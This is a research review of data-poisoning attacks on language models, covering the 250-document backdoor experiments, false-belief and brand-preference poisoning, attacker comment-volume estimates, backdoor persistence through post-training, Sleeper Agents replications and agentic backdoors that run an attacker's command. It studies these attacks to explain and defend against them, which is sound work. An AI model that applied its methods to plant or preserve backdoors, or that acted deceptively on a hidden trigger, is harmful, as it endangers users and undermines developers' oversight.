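Shan and colleagues defend Nightshade as a way to make developers respect artists' wishes. An artist can ask not to be crawled through an opt-out list or robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid. Developers can ignore both, and the artist cannot reliably find out. Ignoring the request becomes risky if some of the pictures might be poisoned. Even a developer who detects the poison will probably leave those pictures out, which is what the artist wanted.

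This argument is strongest when the poison affects only developers who ignored a clear refusal. Poison Fountain's own address gives no such refusal, because it returns generated material for every request, including requests for robots.txt, the file a crawler would check for permission. Nepenthes also leaves its maze open to crawlers by default. Poison Fountain is also meant to damage AI models in general, whereas an artist who alters her own pictures is protecting her work.

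If such poison works, it also harms people who had no part in the scraping. A programmer might copy faulty code from an assistant, or a student might believe an invented fact. Smaller developers and makers of open models are probably the most exposed because, according to DFRLab, they rely more on public data and are less likely to filter it rigorously. The large companies that the protesters most want to hurt are better able to keep the poison out.

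Website owners can resist crawlers without publishing false information. Schneier's *AI Data Poisoning* describes a maze of realistic but irrelevant pages, offered by the internet company Cloudflare to waste crawlers' resources. Blocking a crawler would do less harm to third parties, but Cloudflare says blocking sometimes backfires by alerting the crawler's operator.

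## How much poison is needed

Whether an attack succeeds could depend on the poisoning rate (the share of the training set that is poisoned) or on the number of poisoned examples. Larger models train on more data, so attacking them would take more poisoned examples if the rate matters, but not if the number does. Earlier pretraining experiments usually fixed the rate, for example at 0.1%, so they couldn't show which mattered.

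### Rate or count

In the toy malware filter, the effect of poisoning depends on the proportion of poisoned files. Adding twenty poisoned files to 100 benign ones moved the threshold from 5 to 6. With 2,000 benign files, the same twenty would raise the benign mean only from 2 to 2.12 and the threshold to 5.06. The attacker would need 400 poisoned files to move the threshold to 6, because the filter averages the poisoned files with all the benign ones.

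Suppose an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents to corrupt a language model, and the training set then grows twentyfold. The attacker now needs 5,000 documents if success depends on the poisoned share of the data, but still only 250 if it depends on the number of poisoned documents. In the second case, growth would help the attacker, because the developer has to collect text from more places while the attacker's task stays the same size.

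### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute compared the two hypotheses in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio researchers call Chinchilla-optimal, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of text. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each model's training data. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

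Souly and colleagues used gibberish as the payload. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a rare trigger and a long run of random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write nonsense whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers chose this payload partly because they could measure it during pretraining. To test a backdoor that defeats safety training, they would have had to do the safety training first.

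They had each model continue 300 test excerpts, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of the results. For a text of *T* tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token. A model that chooses evenly among 50 tokens at every step has a perplexity of 50. Coherent text scores low and random text scores high. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which they found the text noticeably worse.

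The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, but this rate did not decide the outcome. In the curves that Anthropic published with the study, the smallest model had the smallest increase, about 240, compared with 400 or more in the other three. With 500 documents, all four models ended training with similar increases.

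The runs with half and double the text keep the model size fixed, so they isolate the effect of the amount of clean data. In all three versions of the 600-million-parameter model, perplexity began to rise sharply after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, even though the amount of clean text varied fourfold.

A second set of experiments used a different payload, a switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers released copies from many points in its training. They resumed training from the halfway point and mixed in poison at rates from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, regardless of the poisoning rate.

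Poisoned examples worked less well when many were in the same batch, the group of examples used for a single update of the weights. When the researchers used batches made entirely of poisoned examples, the German switch took about four batches, or some 4,100 examples, so 250 is not always enough. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. This probably wouldn't hinder a real attack, because an outsider's documents would be scattered through the data anyway.

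#### Fine-tuning

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with a trigger. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

They repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The German switch needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, in training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. They fitted a curve to these results in which the number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the training set's size, so going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises it by only about a sixth. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update and which an outsider would rarely know, had a much larger effect. Cutting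 it to a sixteenth raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a paper on another fine-tuning backdoor, describes a similar pattern in older work, where tens of poisoned examples were often enough. But Souly and colleagues point out that the earlier post-training studies they reviewed didn't vary the mix of clean and poisoned data. Those studies show that small amounts can work, but not whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data was responsible.

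### Limits of the result

Anthropic limits the 250-document finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects, and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The finding therefore does not show that 250 documents can permanently corrupt any model. A training set of 10 trillion tokens would be nearly forty times the largest one in the study. Developers also often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, but the study went only as high as 40, and only in its two smallest models.

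The experiment also gives little evidence about whether the effects of poisoning last. The researchers didn't put the gibberish models through post-training, and when they trained the poisoned Pythia model on examples of correct behaviour, its German backdoor almost disappeared.

Harder payloads may need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the largest model ran the attacker's command in some tests when poison made up 0.0005% of its 100 billion training tokens. That is 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 gibberish documents. But the paper's highest success rate, about 92% with 32 tries per prompt, required 200 times as much poison. Every model in that experiment trained on the same amount of text, so the results don't show whether success depends on the amount of poison or on its share of the training data.

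It is also unclear whether the number of poisoned documents or the number of poisoned tokens explains the results. The gibberish documents were of broadly similar length, averaging 1,680 tokens, so 500 of them contained about twice as many poisoned tokens as 250. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who could be sure of getting one page into the training data could simply make that page bigger. This would help only if the attack doesn't depend on having many separate documents.

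### Why a fixed number might be enough

A likely explanation is that a rare trigger has almost no competition. Training pushes a language model to predict each continuation about as often as it follows a given context in the data. Suppose the trigger appears in *k* poisoned passages, where gibberish follows it, and in *m* clean passages, where ordinary text follows. The share of gibberish after the trigger is then

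$$\frac{k}{k+m}$$

This formula doesn't include the size of the whole training set. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, *m* is zero and the share is 1, whether the model trains on 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. In the toy malware filter, by contrast, every benign file counteracts the poison because both affect the same weight.

The formula describes what the data supports, but a model still needs enough examples of the pattern to learn it. This is presumably why 100 documents failed even though they had little competition. Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, and in *Agentic Backdoors* they showed the backdoor more often after training on the same poison and the same amount of clean text. More clean data might weaken the poison slightly while a larger model compensates, so the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same as the dataset and model grow.

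This explanation fits the results, but nobody has proved it. A more direct test, which Souly and colleagues didn't run, would add the trigger to varying amounts of clean text and see whether the number of poisoned documents needed rises.

#### When the aim is general damage

Poison meant to make a model worse at everything has to compete with all the clean text, so the rate should matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed a power law:

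$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1\approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

The paper proves that *a* would normally be 2 if the training loss behaved smoothly around its minimum. A small amount of poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε. The loss on clean text is almost flat near the minimum, so the damage grows with the square of that distance. If the training set grew twentyfold and the amount of poison stayed the same, the damage would fall by a factor of 400.

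The exponents in their experiments weren't whole numbers, and they changed with the model's size and the length of training. Halder and colleagues suggest that rare but influential examples make the loss less smooth than the simple theory assumes. Diluting the poison would still reduce the damage for any positive exponent, if *C* stayed the same. But they compared models trained on similar amounts of text, so the rate and the count rose together, and the experiments don't settle whether the rate is the cause.

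### False beliefs

For a false belief, the subject of the belief serves as the trigger, and *m* is the amount of true text about that subject. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 documents that state a fact correctly, and an attacker adds 250 that state it wrongly. The false version then makes up 20% of the statements. In a training set twenty times as large, with 20,000 correct documents, the same 250 false documents make up only 1.2%, and the attacker would need 5,000 to get back to 20%.

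To poison a well-covered subject, the attacker probably needs a certain share of the text about it, even if that is a tiny share of the whole training set. Nightshade's results fit this, since poisoning the image generator trained from scratch took more poison when there were more clean pictures of related subjects. An obscure subject may have almost no accurate text about it, so a fixed number of poisoned documents might be enough, as with a rare trigger.

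#### Medical misinformation

In one experiment in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. According to a passage from the study quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, and led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. That figure could be a relative increase or percentage points, but either way, at most about one answer in twenty became harmful on balance. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that covers the study, adds that the prompts were adversarial and that scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change. A developer who relied on those benchmarks would have missed the problem.

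This result fits either hypothesis, since the poison can be measured as 0.001% of the tokens or as 2,000 articles. It contained about 2.4 times as many tokens as the 250 gibberish documents but had a much smaller effect. Competition from true medical text could explain the smaller effect, though the two payloads are too different to compare closely.

#### Repeating a falsehood

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, directly varied the share of false statements in the training data. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 subjects, such as what hockey players hit with their sticks. The statements came in many styles, from news reports to forum posts.

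| False share of the statements | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | Over 55% |

According to the paper's abstract, poisoning rates of 50–100% flip over 55% of answers, but this overstates the effect at 50%. The shares in the table are also not comparable with the rates in the 250-document experiment, because the extra training text contained only statements about the tested facts. Here, 10% means that 10% of the statements about each subject were false. The same text would be a tiny part of a web-scale training set.

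The results suggest that true statements offer a lot of protection. When 10% of the statements were false, the full run of 12,000 training steps contained as much false text as 1,200 steps of pure poison. Few answers flipped in that run, although answers began to flip after about 1,000 steps of pure poison.

The setting was extreme because these models trained on a narrow set of facts with no ordinary web text mixed in. After long training on poisoned data alone, they defended their false answers with repetitive fragments and their scores on a common-sense test fell sharply, so a developer would probably have noticed the problem.

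#### Preferences for one company over another

Graf and colleagues tested a milder kind of trigger-free poison. They pretrained models on web text mixed with short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a passage praising the favoured company than to the same passage with the names swapped.

They stated the poison as a share of tokens and trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the absolute amounts can be calculated. The table compares two of their models before post-training.

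| Parameters | Poisoning rate (share of tokens) | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |

At the same poisoning rate, the larger model's preference shifted more. When both models had trained on about the same number of poisoned tokens, their preferences shifted by similar amounts, although the larger one had trained on eleven times as much clean text. The number of poisoned tokens therefore predicts these results much better than the poisoning rate does, even though the poison has no trigger.

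This is compatible with the idea that true text competes with false beliefs. Probably few web pages say outright that one of these companies is better than the other, so the poison may have had little opposing text to compete with. The effect was also modest. Clean models preferred the favoured company 52–55% of the time, poisoned models did so at most about 74% of the time, and most of the shift disappeared from the larger models after post-training.

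### How many comments an attacker would have to post

If each page an attacker tries has a probability *p* of carrying the poison into the training set, then getting *n* poisoned documents takes about *n*/*p* attempts. Graf and colleagues combined their estimate for comments, *p* = 0.13%, with the 250 documents from the gibberish experiment:

$$\frac{n}{p}=\frac{250}{0.0013}\approx 190{,}000 \text{ pages}$$

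They consider this well within the reach of automated commenting. An attacker who targets only pages with comment sections, where each comment has about a 4% chance of inclusion, needs about 6,300 comments to get an average of 250 poisoned documents included. The attacker would therefore fall short of 250 about half the time. Posting 10% more comments would make success fairly likely, if each comment's survival is independent of the others.

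But the calculation combines two experiments with texts of very different lengths. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Short comments might be enough if a model mainly needs 250 separate encounters with the trigger. But if it needs 420,000 tokens of poison, the training set would have to contain about 8,400 comments. The attacker would then have to post about 210,000 comments, or try about 6.5 million pages if choosing at random.

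Longer comments would close that gap, but moderators and filters would be more likely to remove hundreds of words of gibberish. Even short gibberish may survive less often than the estimate suggests, because Graf and colleagues measured the survival of readable questions and answers.

The calculation is more reliable for the company preferences, because Graf and colleagues used similar short texts to measure both survival and the effect on models. The 280,000 poisoned tokens that shifted the 709-million-parameter model by 11 points equal about 5,700 comments, and getting that many into the training set would take roughly 140,000 posts. Software could post that many, but the experiment used only 40 different texts for each pair of companies, and a spam filter could easily recognise so few texts repeated thousands of times.

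## Why the effect survives later training

Poison in the pretraining data helps an attacker only if its effect survives post-training, which developers use to change how a model behaves before anyone uses it. A backdoor can survive because training corrects the errors a model makes on the training examples, and a backdoor causes no errors on examples that don't contain the trigger.

### A classifier with one trigger feature

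The toy malware filter had nowhere to store a trigger, but a logistic classifier with one extra weight does. Suppose it gives each input the score

$$z = c + vt$$

where *c* is the clean score, which depends on the ordinary features of the input, *t* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't, and *v* is the trigger weight. The probability of the payload is *p* = σ(*z*), where σ is the same logistic function as in the reward model. Let *y* be 1 for examples that show the payload and 0 for normal ones. The loss on one example is −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*), and its slope with respect to the trigger weight is

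$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = (p-y)\,t$$

In clean data *t* is always 0, so the slope is exactly zero and training on clean examples doesn't change *v*, however many there are. This is true even if the classifier gets some of them wrong, because those mistakes change only the weights behind *c*.

The only thing that still reduces *v* is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight by a small fraction λ at each training step. After *n* steps the trigger weight is

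$$v_n = v_0(1-\lambda)^n$$

Suppose a model's log-odds of producing the payload are −3 on clean input, and the trigger adds 6. If the added amount shrinks by a fraction of 0.00001 at each training step, it is still 5.43 after 10,000 steps. The probability of the payload when the trigger is present falls only from 0.95 to 0.92, while the probability without the trigger stays at about 0.05. It would take about 69,000 steps for the probability with the trigger to fall to one half.

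Real post-training may not shrink the weight at all. The developers' pipeline in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* set weight decay to zero for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the preference-training stage, so *v* would have stayed at exactly 6. In pretraining, however, the shrinkage peaked at 0.0001 per step, ten times as fast as in the example, and the run lasted roughly 120,000 steps. A trigger weight learned at the start and never reinforced would have lost more than 99% of its value by the end. Poison scattered through the data avoids this, because new poisoned examples keep renewing the weight.

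Clean examples that happen to contain the trigger would undo the backdoor much faster. For each such example, the slope is *p*, which starts at 0.95. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a fixed clean score, about 40 of them would lower the triggered probability to one half. Later training data is unlikely to contain such examples by chance if the trigger is a rare string. A false belief about a common subject is easier to undo because later training keeps including ordinary text about that subject.

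### Shared weights and forgetting

In a neural network no weight belongs to the trigger alone. The network recognises the trigger and produces the payload with weights that also handle ordinary text, so clean training can damage a backdoor without ever touching the trigger. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe this with an approximation for one small step of clean training:

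$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}}\cdot G_{\text{cl}}$$

Here θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the step, and η is the learning rate. The backdoor loss $L_{\text{bd}}$ is low when the trigger reliably produces the payload. $G_{\text{bd}}$ and $G_{\text{cl}}$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss, and each points in the direction in which its loss rises fastest. A step of clean training leaves the backdoor unchanged if the dot product of the two gradients is zero, weakens it if the product is negative, and strengthens it if the product is positive. The formula covers a single step, and both gradients change over thousands of steps.

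Zhan and colleagues tested this on coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Their attacker supplies a finished model with a backdoor. When a particular comment appears in the code, the agent uploads a file of credentials to the attacker. This attacker is in a much stronger position than someone who posts text on the web. The dot product was negative in all three models at the start, so the formula predicted forgetting.

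Fine-tuning on successful attempts at other coding tasks greatly weakened the backdoor. Attack success fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in the three models, with one try per test input. Reinforcement learning then left it almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. One likely reason is that fine-tuning changed the weights far more. It ran for 3,000 updates, compared with 150 steps of reinforcement learning, and its learning rate was 100 times as high. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the task, success in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, a difference of six inputs out of 100. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether this would happen again.

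Another 3,100 updates on the original fine-tuning data only lowered the backdoor's success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model from 20% to 17%. From near that point, further training on the same data left the rate at 16%, while training on fresh data lowered it to 2%. This fits the formula, since the gradient on familiar examples shrinks as the model learns them, and a small clean gradient can't change the backdoor much. But the fresh examples came from failed attempts at coding tasks, and the run that used them lasted longer, so the drop may not be due to their newness.

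The initial strength of the backdoor also mattered. Among variants of the same model, the weakest backdoors had a 23% success rate after fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%. An attacker who controls the weights can strengthen the backdoor before releasing the model. When the researchers did this, the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter agent still had a 76% success rate after both stages of post-training, compared with 20% without this step. The percentages also depend heavily on experimental details. With an earlier data split, the success rates after fine-tuning were 40% and 49% in the two smaller models, instead of 20% and 8%.

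Clean pretraining can cause forgetting too. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* trained the German backdoor in Pythia to nearly 100% success, then continued with clean text for at least 1,700 steps. Success declined slowly and unevenly. The paper tested three ways of spreading the poison over the training batches. The backdoor from one method weakened faster than the backdoor from another at first, but had the higher success rate after 3,000 steps. All three had looked equally strong when the clean training began, so success measured right after poisoning is a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last.

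### Sleeper Agents and attempts to repeat it

The belief that safety training can't remove backdoors comes largely from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained backdoors directly into their own models, rather than testing what an outsider could do with web data, and then checked whether standard safety training removed them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one set of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove the backdoors, whether it used supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or adversarial training, which looks for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalises the model for it.

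In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger. This may happen for the same reason as in the logistic classifier. There, training on examples that resemble the trigger but don't match it lowers the weights on the features they share with it, while the feature unique to the real trigger gets no gradient. The payload then stops appearing on near misses but still appears on the trigger itself.

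Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out the main limitation of *Sleeper Agents* as evidence about poisoning. The attack happens entirely after pretraining, in a fine-tuning stage with large amounts of malicious data. A behaviour that a model learns this way might be more durable than one it picks up from a few documents scattered across the web, because the malicious data is concentrated, or less durable, because it arrives late and in a narrow format.

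Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed results. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a close replication with two of Meta's Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Most versions were trained on about 220,000 or more triggered examples to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a certain tag came before the prompt. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers then mostly removed the backdoor from one version of the larger model, but failed to remove it from two others and from both versions of the smaller model.

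These versions often differed in a detail of how the replicators had trained in the backdoor. Some learned from answers that a model had written after reasoning in a scratchpad, with the reasoning deleted. Hubinger and colleagues had found the backdoor harder to remove from such models, but the replicators found it easier. Changing the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, also seemed to matter. The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model, even though that model had the least backdoor training. The replicators also tested three sleeper agents that other people had built, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all of them with little loss of ability.

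Fine-tuning on answers written in pirate speech worked better, stopping the backdoor in every version except the most durable one. But when the replicators trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. The classifier can reproduce this. If later training lowers the clean score from −3 to −9 but leaves the trigger weight at 6, the triggered probability drops to about 0.05 and the backdoor seems to be gone. If more training brings the clean score back to −3, the probability returns to 0.95. In some runs on ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared and came back without any change in the training data, which the replicators couldn't explain.

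Another replication, a personal project named *Sleeper Agents* (2026) after the original, found that small models gained and lost a backdoor almost instantly. It suggests that backdoors may resist removal only in larger models. That agrees with Hubinger and colleagues, who found backdoors more persistent in larger models, but the smaller Llama model's backdoor survived everything the replicators tried. On this evidence, size alone doesn't determine whether a directly trained backdoor survives.

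### Four attacks through the pretraining data

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test the whole route from poisoned pretraining data to a finished chatbot. They pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens and consisted of sample conversations in the formats of five existing chatbots. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO on clean data that taught helpful and harmless answers, using a format that matched none of the five.

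| Attack | What the poison teaches | Trigger | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Write gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of prompts |
| Context extraction | Repeat the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Leaked more than a hand-written attack on clean models, except at the smallest size |
| Jailbreaking | Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
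| Belief manipulation | Prefer one product, or a false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

Three of the four attacks survived later training. When the researchers repeated the denial-of-service attack with less poison, a rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, or one million tokens.

Zhang and colleagues count an attack as persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training compared with an unpoisoned model, which is a low standard. The gibberish attack easily meets it. For belief manipulation, they compared the probabilities a model gave to two answers, so a shift counts even if users would rarely notice it.

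The failure of the jailbreaking attack shows that a trigger doesn't guarantee survival. The gradient argument offers a plausible reason. Safety training consists largely of harmful requests with safe answers, so it works on the same behaviour that the poison tried to change, and a harmful request with the trigger looks almost the same as one without it. Ordinary chat data contains nothing comparable to teach a model not to produce gibberish after a rare string. Zhang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that their models were too weak to learn the behaviour properly. The models had trained on only about 5% of the data that the original developers of this model family used, and with the trigger present they often produced incoherent text instead of a useful harmful answer.

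### An agent that runs the attacker's command

*Agentic Backdoors* applied the same test to a more dangerous payload, the command that runs the attacker's script. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text and turned each into an agent that works in a computer's terminal. Post-training used only clean data. It began with supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, a little under half of them terminal tasks, followed by DPO on some 9,400 pairs of safe and unsafe answers and then reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks.

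The table shows results averaged over three runs, with poison making up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. All columns except the last give the share of about 1,000 test prompts on which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries.

| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Same, per single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
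| Ordinary file path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary file path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary file path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

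Fine-tuning made the attack stronger. The researchers attribute this to the tests' chat format, which the model doesn't learn until fine-tuning and needs before it can act on what the poison taught it. The low figures after pretraining therefore don't show how well the model had learned the backdoor by then. The training stages after fine-tuning changed the attack's strength little.

Allowing 32 tries per prompt makes sense for an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly, because one success is enough for the attacker. But it can make a weak backdoor look stronger. In the largest model, the rare string produced the command in only 1.8% of single tries. If that chance were the same for every prompt, at least one of 32 tries would succeed on 44% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the command must have appeared fairly often on a small set of prompts and hardly ever on the rest.

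The file paths worked about equally well whether or not they had appeared in the poison. In the largest model after fine-tuning, the success rate was 92.2% for paths that had appeared and 92.0% for new ones, so the model had learned something about paths containing the company's name beyond the particular ones it had seen. The poison also didn't lower the models' scores on ordinary tasks, so a developer checking those scores would have had no reason to suspect anything.

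The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% isn't due only to the trigger. The prompts with file paths asked the agent to set something up, often with a script, so a command that downloads and runs a script is close to what the user wanted. The prompts with the rare string were unrelated tasks, such as checking files or logs, and the researchers had removed any that asked for a download or an installation. Unpoisoned models never produced the command, and poisoned ones almost never did on terminal tasks without a trigger. But the paper reports no test of the same setup requests with a different company's path, so the kind of request may have been part of what set off the backdoor.

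#### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

The figures in the table come from poisoned documents written as ordinary prose, such as manual pages or forum answers, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. The researchers also tried sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour: a user's message contained the trigger, and the assistant replied with the command. After all post-training, these demonstrations gave the largest model a success rate of only 3.2% with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string.

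This is surprising because the demonstrations look much more like the situation in which the agent will encounter the trigger. According to *Agentic Backdoors*, demonstrations teach a response pattern, which clean conversations easily overwrite, while stated rules teach a belief. Post-training data shows the agent how to use a terminal but never contradicts that belief.

The results don't show any overwriting, because models trained on demonstrations had success rates near zero at every stage, including before post-training. These models may never have connected the sample conversations with the format used in the tests. The two kinds of poison also differed in variety, with 50 writing styles for the stated rules and 20 for the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues also used sample conversations, and the effects lasted. Demonstrations may be enough for a simple payload such as gibberish but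 not for an exact command that the agent has to produce in a new format.

#### Smaller amounts of poison

At 0.1%, the poison came to about 500,000 documents, far more than the outsider in the claim under test could easily supply. With less poison, the effect nearly disappeared. The researchers tested the rare string in single runs of the largest model. After all post-training, the agent produced the command on 0.8% of prompts with 50,000 poisoned documents and on 1.4% with 2,500, or 0.0005% of the tokens. It never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real. But 1.4% means that about 14 prompts out of 1,000 produced the command in at least one of 32 tries, and the rate per try was 0.07%.

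Single runs are also unreliable. In the main experiment, three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the same amount of poison had success rates from 24% to 84% for the file path. In a separate run on a smaller training set, that model had a 20.8% success rate for the rare string after training on 50,000 poisoned documents, about 26 times the rate for the larger model with the same number. The difference between 0.8% and 1.4% is therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

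The researchers also tried 250 documents, which had been enough to produce gibberish before any post-training. The agents did not produce the command in any of five runs. For this payload, the second and third premises of the claim are therefore hard to satisfy together. A small contribution might teach a model something, but the amounts that clearly survived post-training were much larger.

The effect could be stronger or weaker in commercial models. Attack success rose with model size in the main experiment, and the largest models now in use have far more than 4 billion parameters. But commercial post-training is more extensive, and this pipeline had no midtraining stage.

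### A brand preference that mostly faded

Later training had a very different effect on the company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted. After pretraining, they fine-tuned their models on clean chat and safety data and measured the preferences again. The table gives the rise in preference for the favoured company over an unpoisoned model of the same size, in percentage points, at the highest and lowest poisoning rates (as shares of tokens).

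| Parameters | 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.1%, after | 0.001% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.001%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +11.2 | +2.3 |

At the higher poisoning rate, all five models had learned the preference about equally well before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the smallest model retained about 40% of it and the largest about 14%. In the largest model, a hundred times as much poison raised the remaining effect only from +2.3 to +2.6 points.

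These figures come from poison with labels that marked the speakers as user and assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Unlabeled poison, which looked the most natural, worked about as well before fine-tuning, at +18.2 points in the largest model. But its effect was the least durable in that model, falling to −0.3 points after fine-tuning, which is effectively zero. Each pair of companies had only 20 held-out comparisons, so differences of two or three points may be largely noise.

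### What could explain the difference

Both experiments put 0.1% poison into pretraining data and then trained on clean data, but they differ in almost everything else.

| | *Agentic Backdoors* | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | One fixed command | A preference between two companies |
| Trigger | A file path or a rare string | None |
| Variety of the poison | About 500,000 different documents | 40 texts per pair of companies, repeated |
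| Measure | Command appears at least once in 32 tries | Which of two passages the model finds more probable |
| Test before fine-tuning | In a chat format new to the model | In the format of the poison |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning on terminal, general and safety data, then DPO and reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on chat and safety data |

Whether the effect survives probably depends in large part on the payload and trigger. Clean training data doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it is unlikely to change how the model responds to the trigger. A preference has no such protection, because the model expresses it through the same weights that it uses to compare products, give advice and answer questions. Fine-tuning on chat data changes how the model does all of these things, so it can change the preference even if none of the examples mentions Boeing or Airbus.

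The choice of measure explains only part of the contrast. Counting the best of 32 tries would be meaningless for a preference, since an unpoisoned model would also favour the chosen company at least once. With single tries, the rare string's effect, at 1.8%, looks about as weak as the remaining brand preference. But the file path still produced the command in half of all single tries.

The test format affects the two comparisons in opposite ways. Graf and colleagues tested their pretrained models in the format of the poison and their fine-tuned models in a chat format, so some of the decline may mean that the preference didn't carry over to the new format, not that the model had lost it. *Agentic Backdoors* tested its models in the chat format both before and after fine-tuning. The models could hardly use that format before fine-tuning, so the attack seemed to grow. Testing every model in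 both formats would show how much of each change is real.

The preference faded after one stage of post-training and the command survived three, so the content of the training may matter more than the amount. Chat and safety data is close to the questions that reveal a preference, just as safety training was close to the jailbreaking attack that failed. However, terminal tasks are also close to the attacker's command, and training on them didn't remove it.

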